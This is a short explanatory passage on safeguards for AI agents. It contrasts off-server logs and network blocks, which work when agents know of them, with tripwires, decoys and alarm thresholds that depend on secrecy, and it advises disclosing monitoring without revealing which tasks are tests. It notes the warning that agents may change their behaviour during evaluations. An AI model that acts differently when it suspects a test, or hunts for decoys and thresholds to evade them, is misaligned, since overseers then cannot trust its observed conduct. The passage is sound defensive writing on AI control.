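Some safeguards work almost as well when people know about them. An agent that knows its logs go to another server still can't delete them, and a network that blocks all unapproved connections does so whether or not the agent expects it. These safeguards can have flaws, so the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in its research environments.

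Tripwires depend on secrecy, as do the exact thresholds at which some rules raise an alarm. An organisation can keep these details from its agents while its security staff know where every decoy is and can remove any of them. As with a honeypot, the owner knows what is hidden. This secrecy does not justify an AI company hiding a component from its customers.

Organisations should still disclose their monitoring, especially to employees. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, which is a reason not to reveal which tasks are tests. But an organisation can announce that it monitors every task without saying which ones are tests or where its decoys are.
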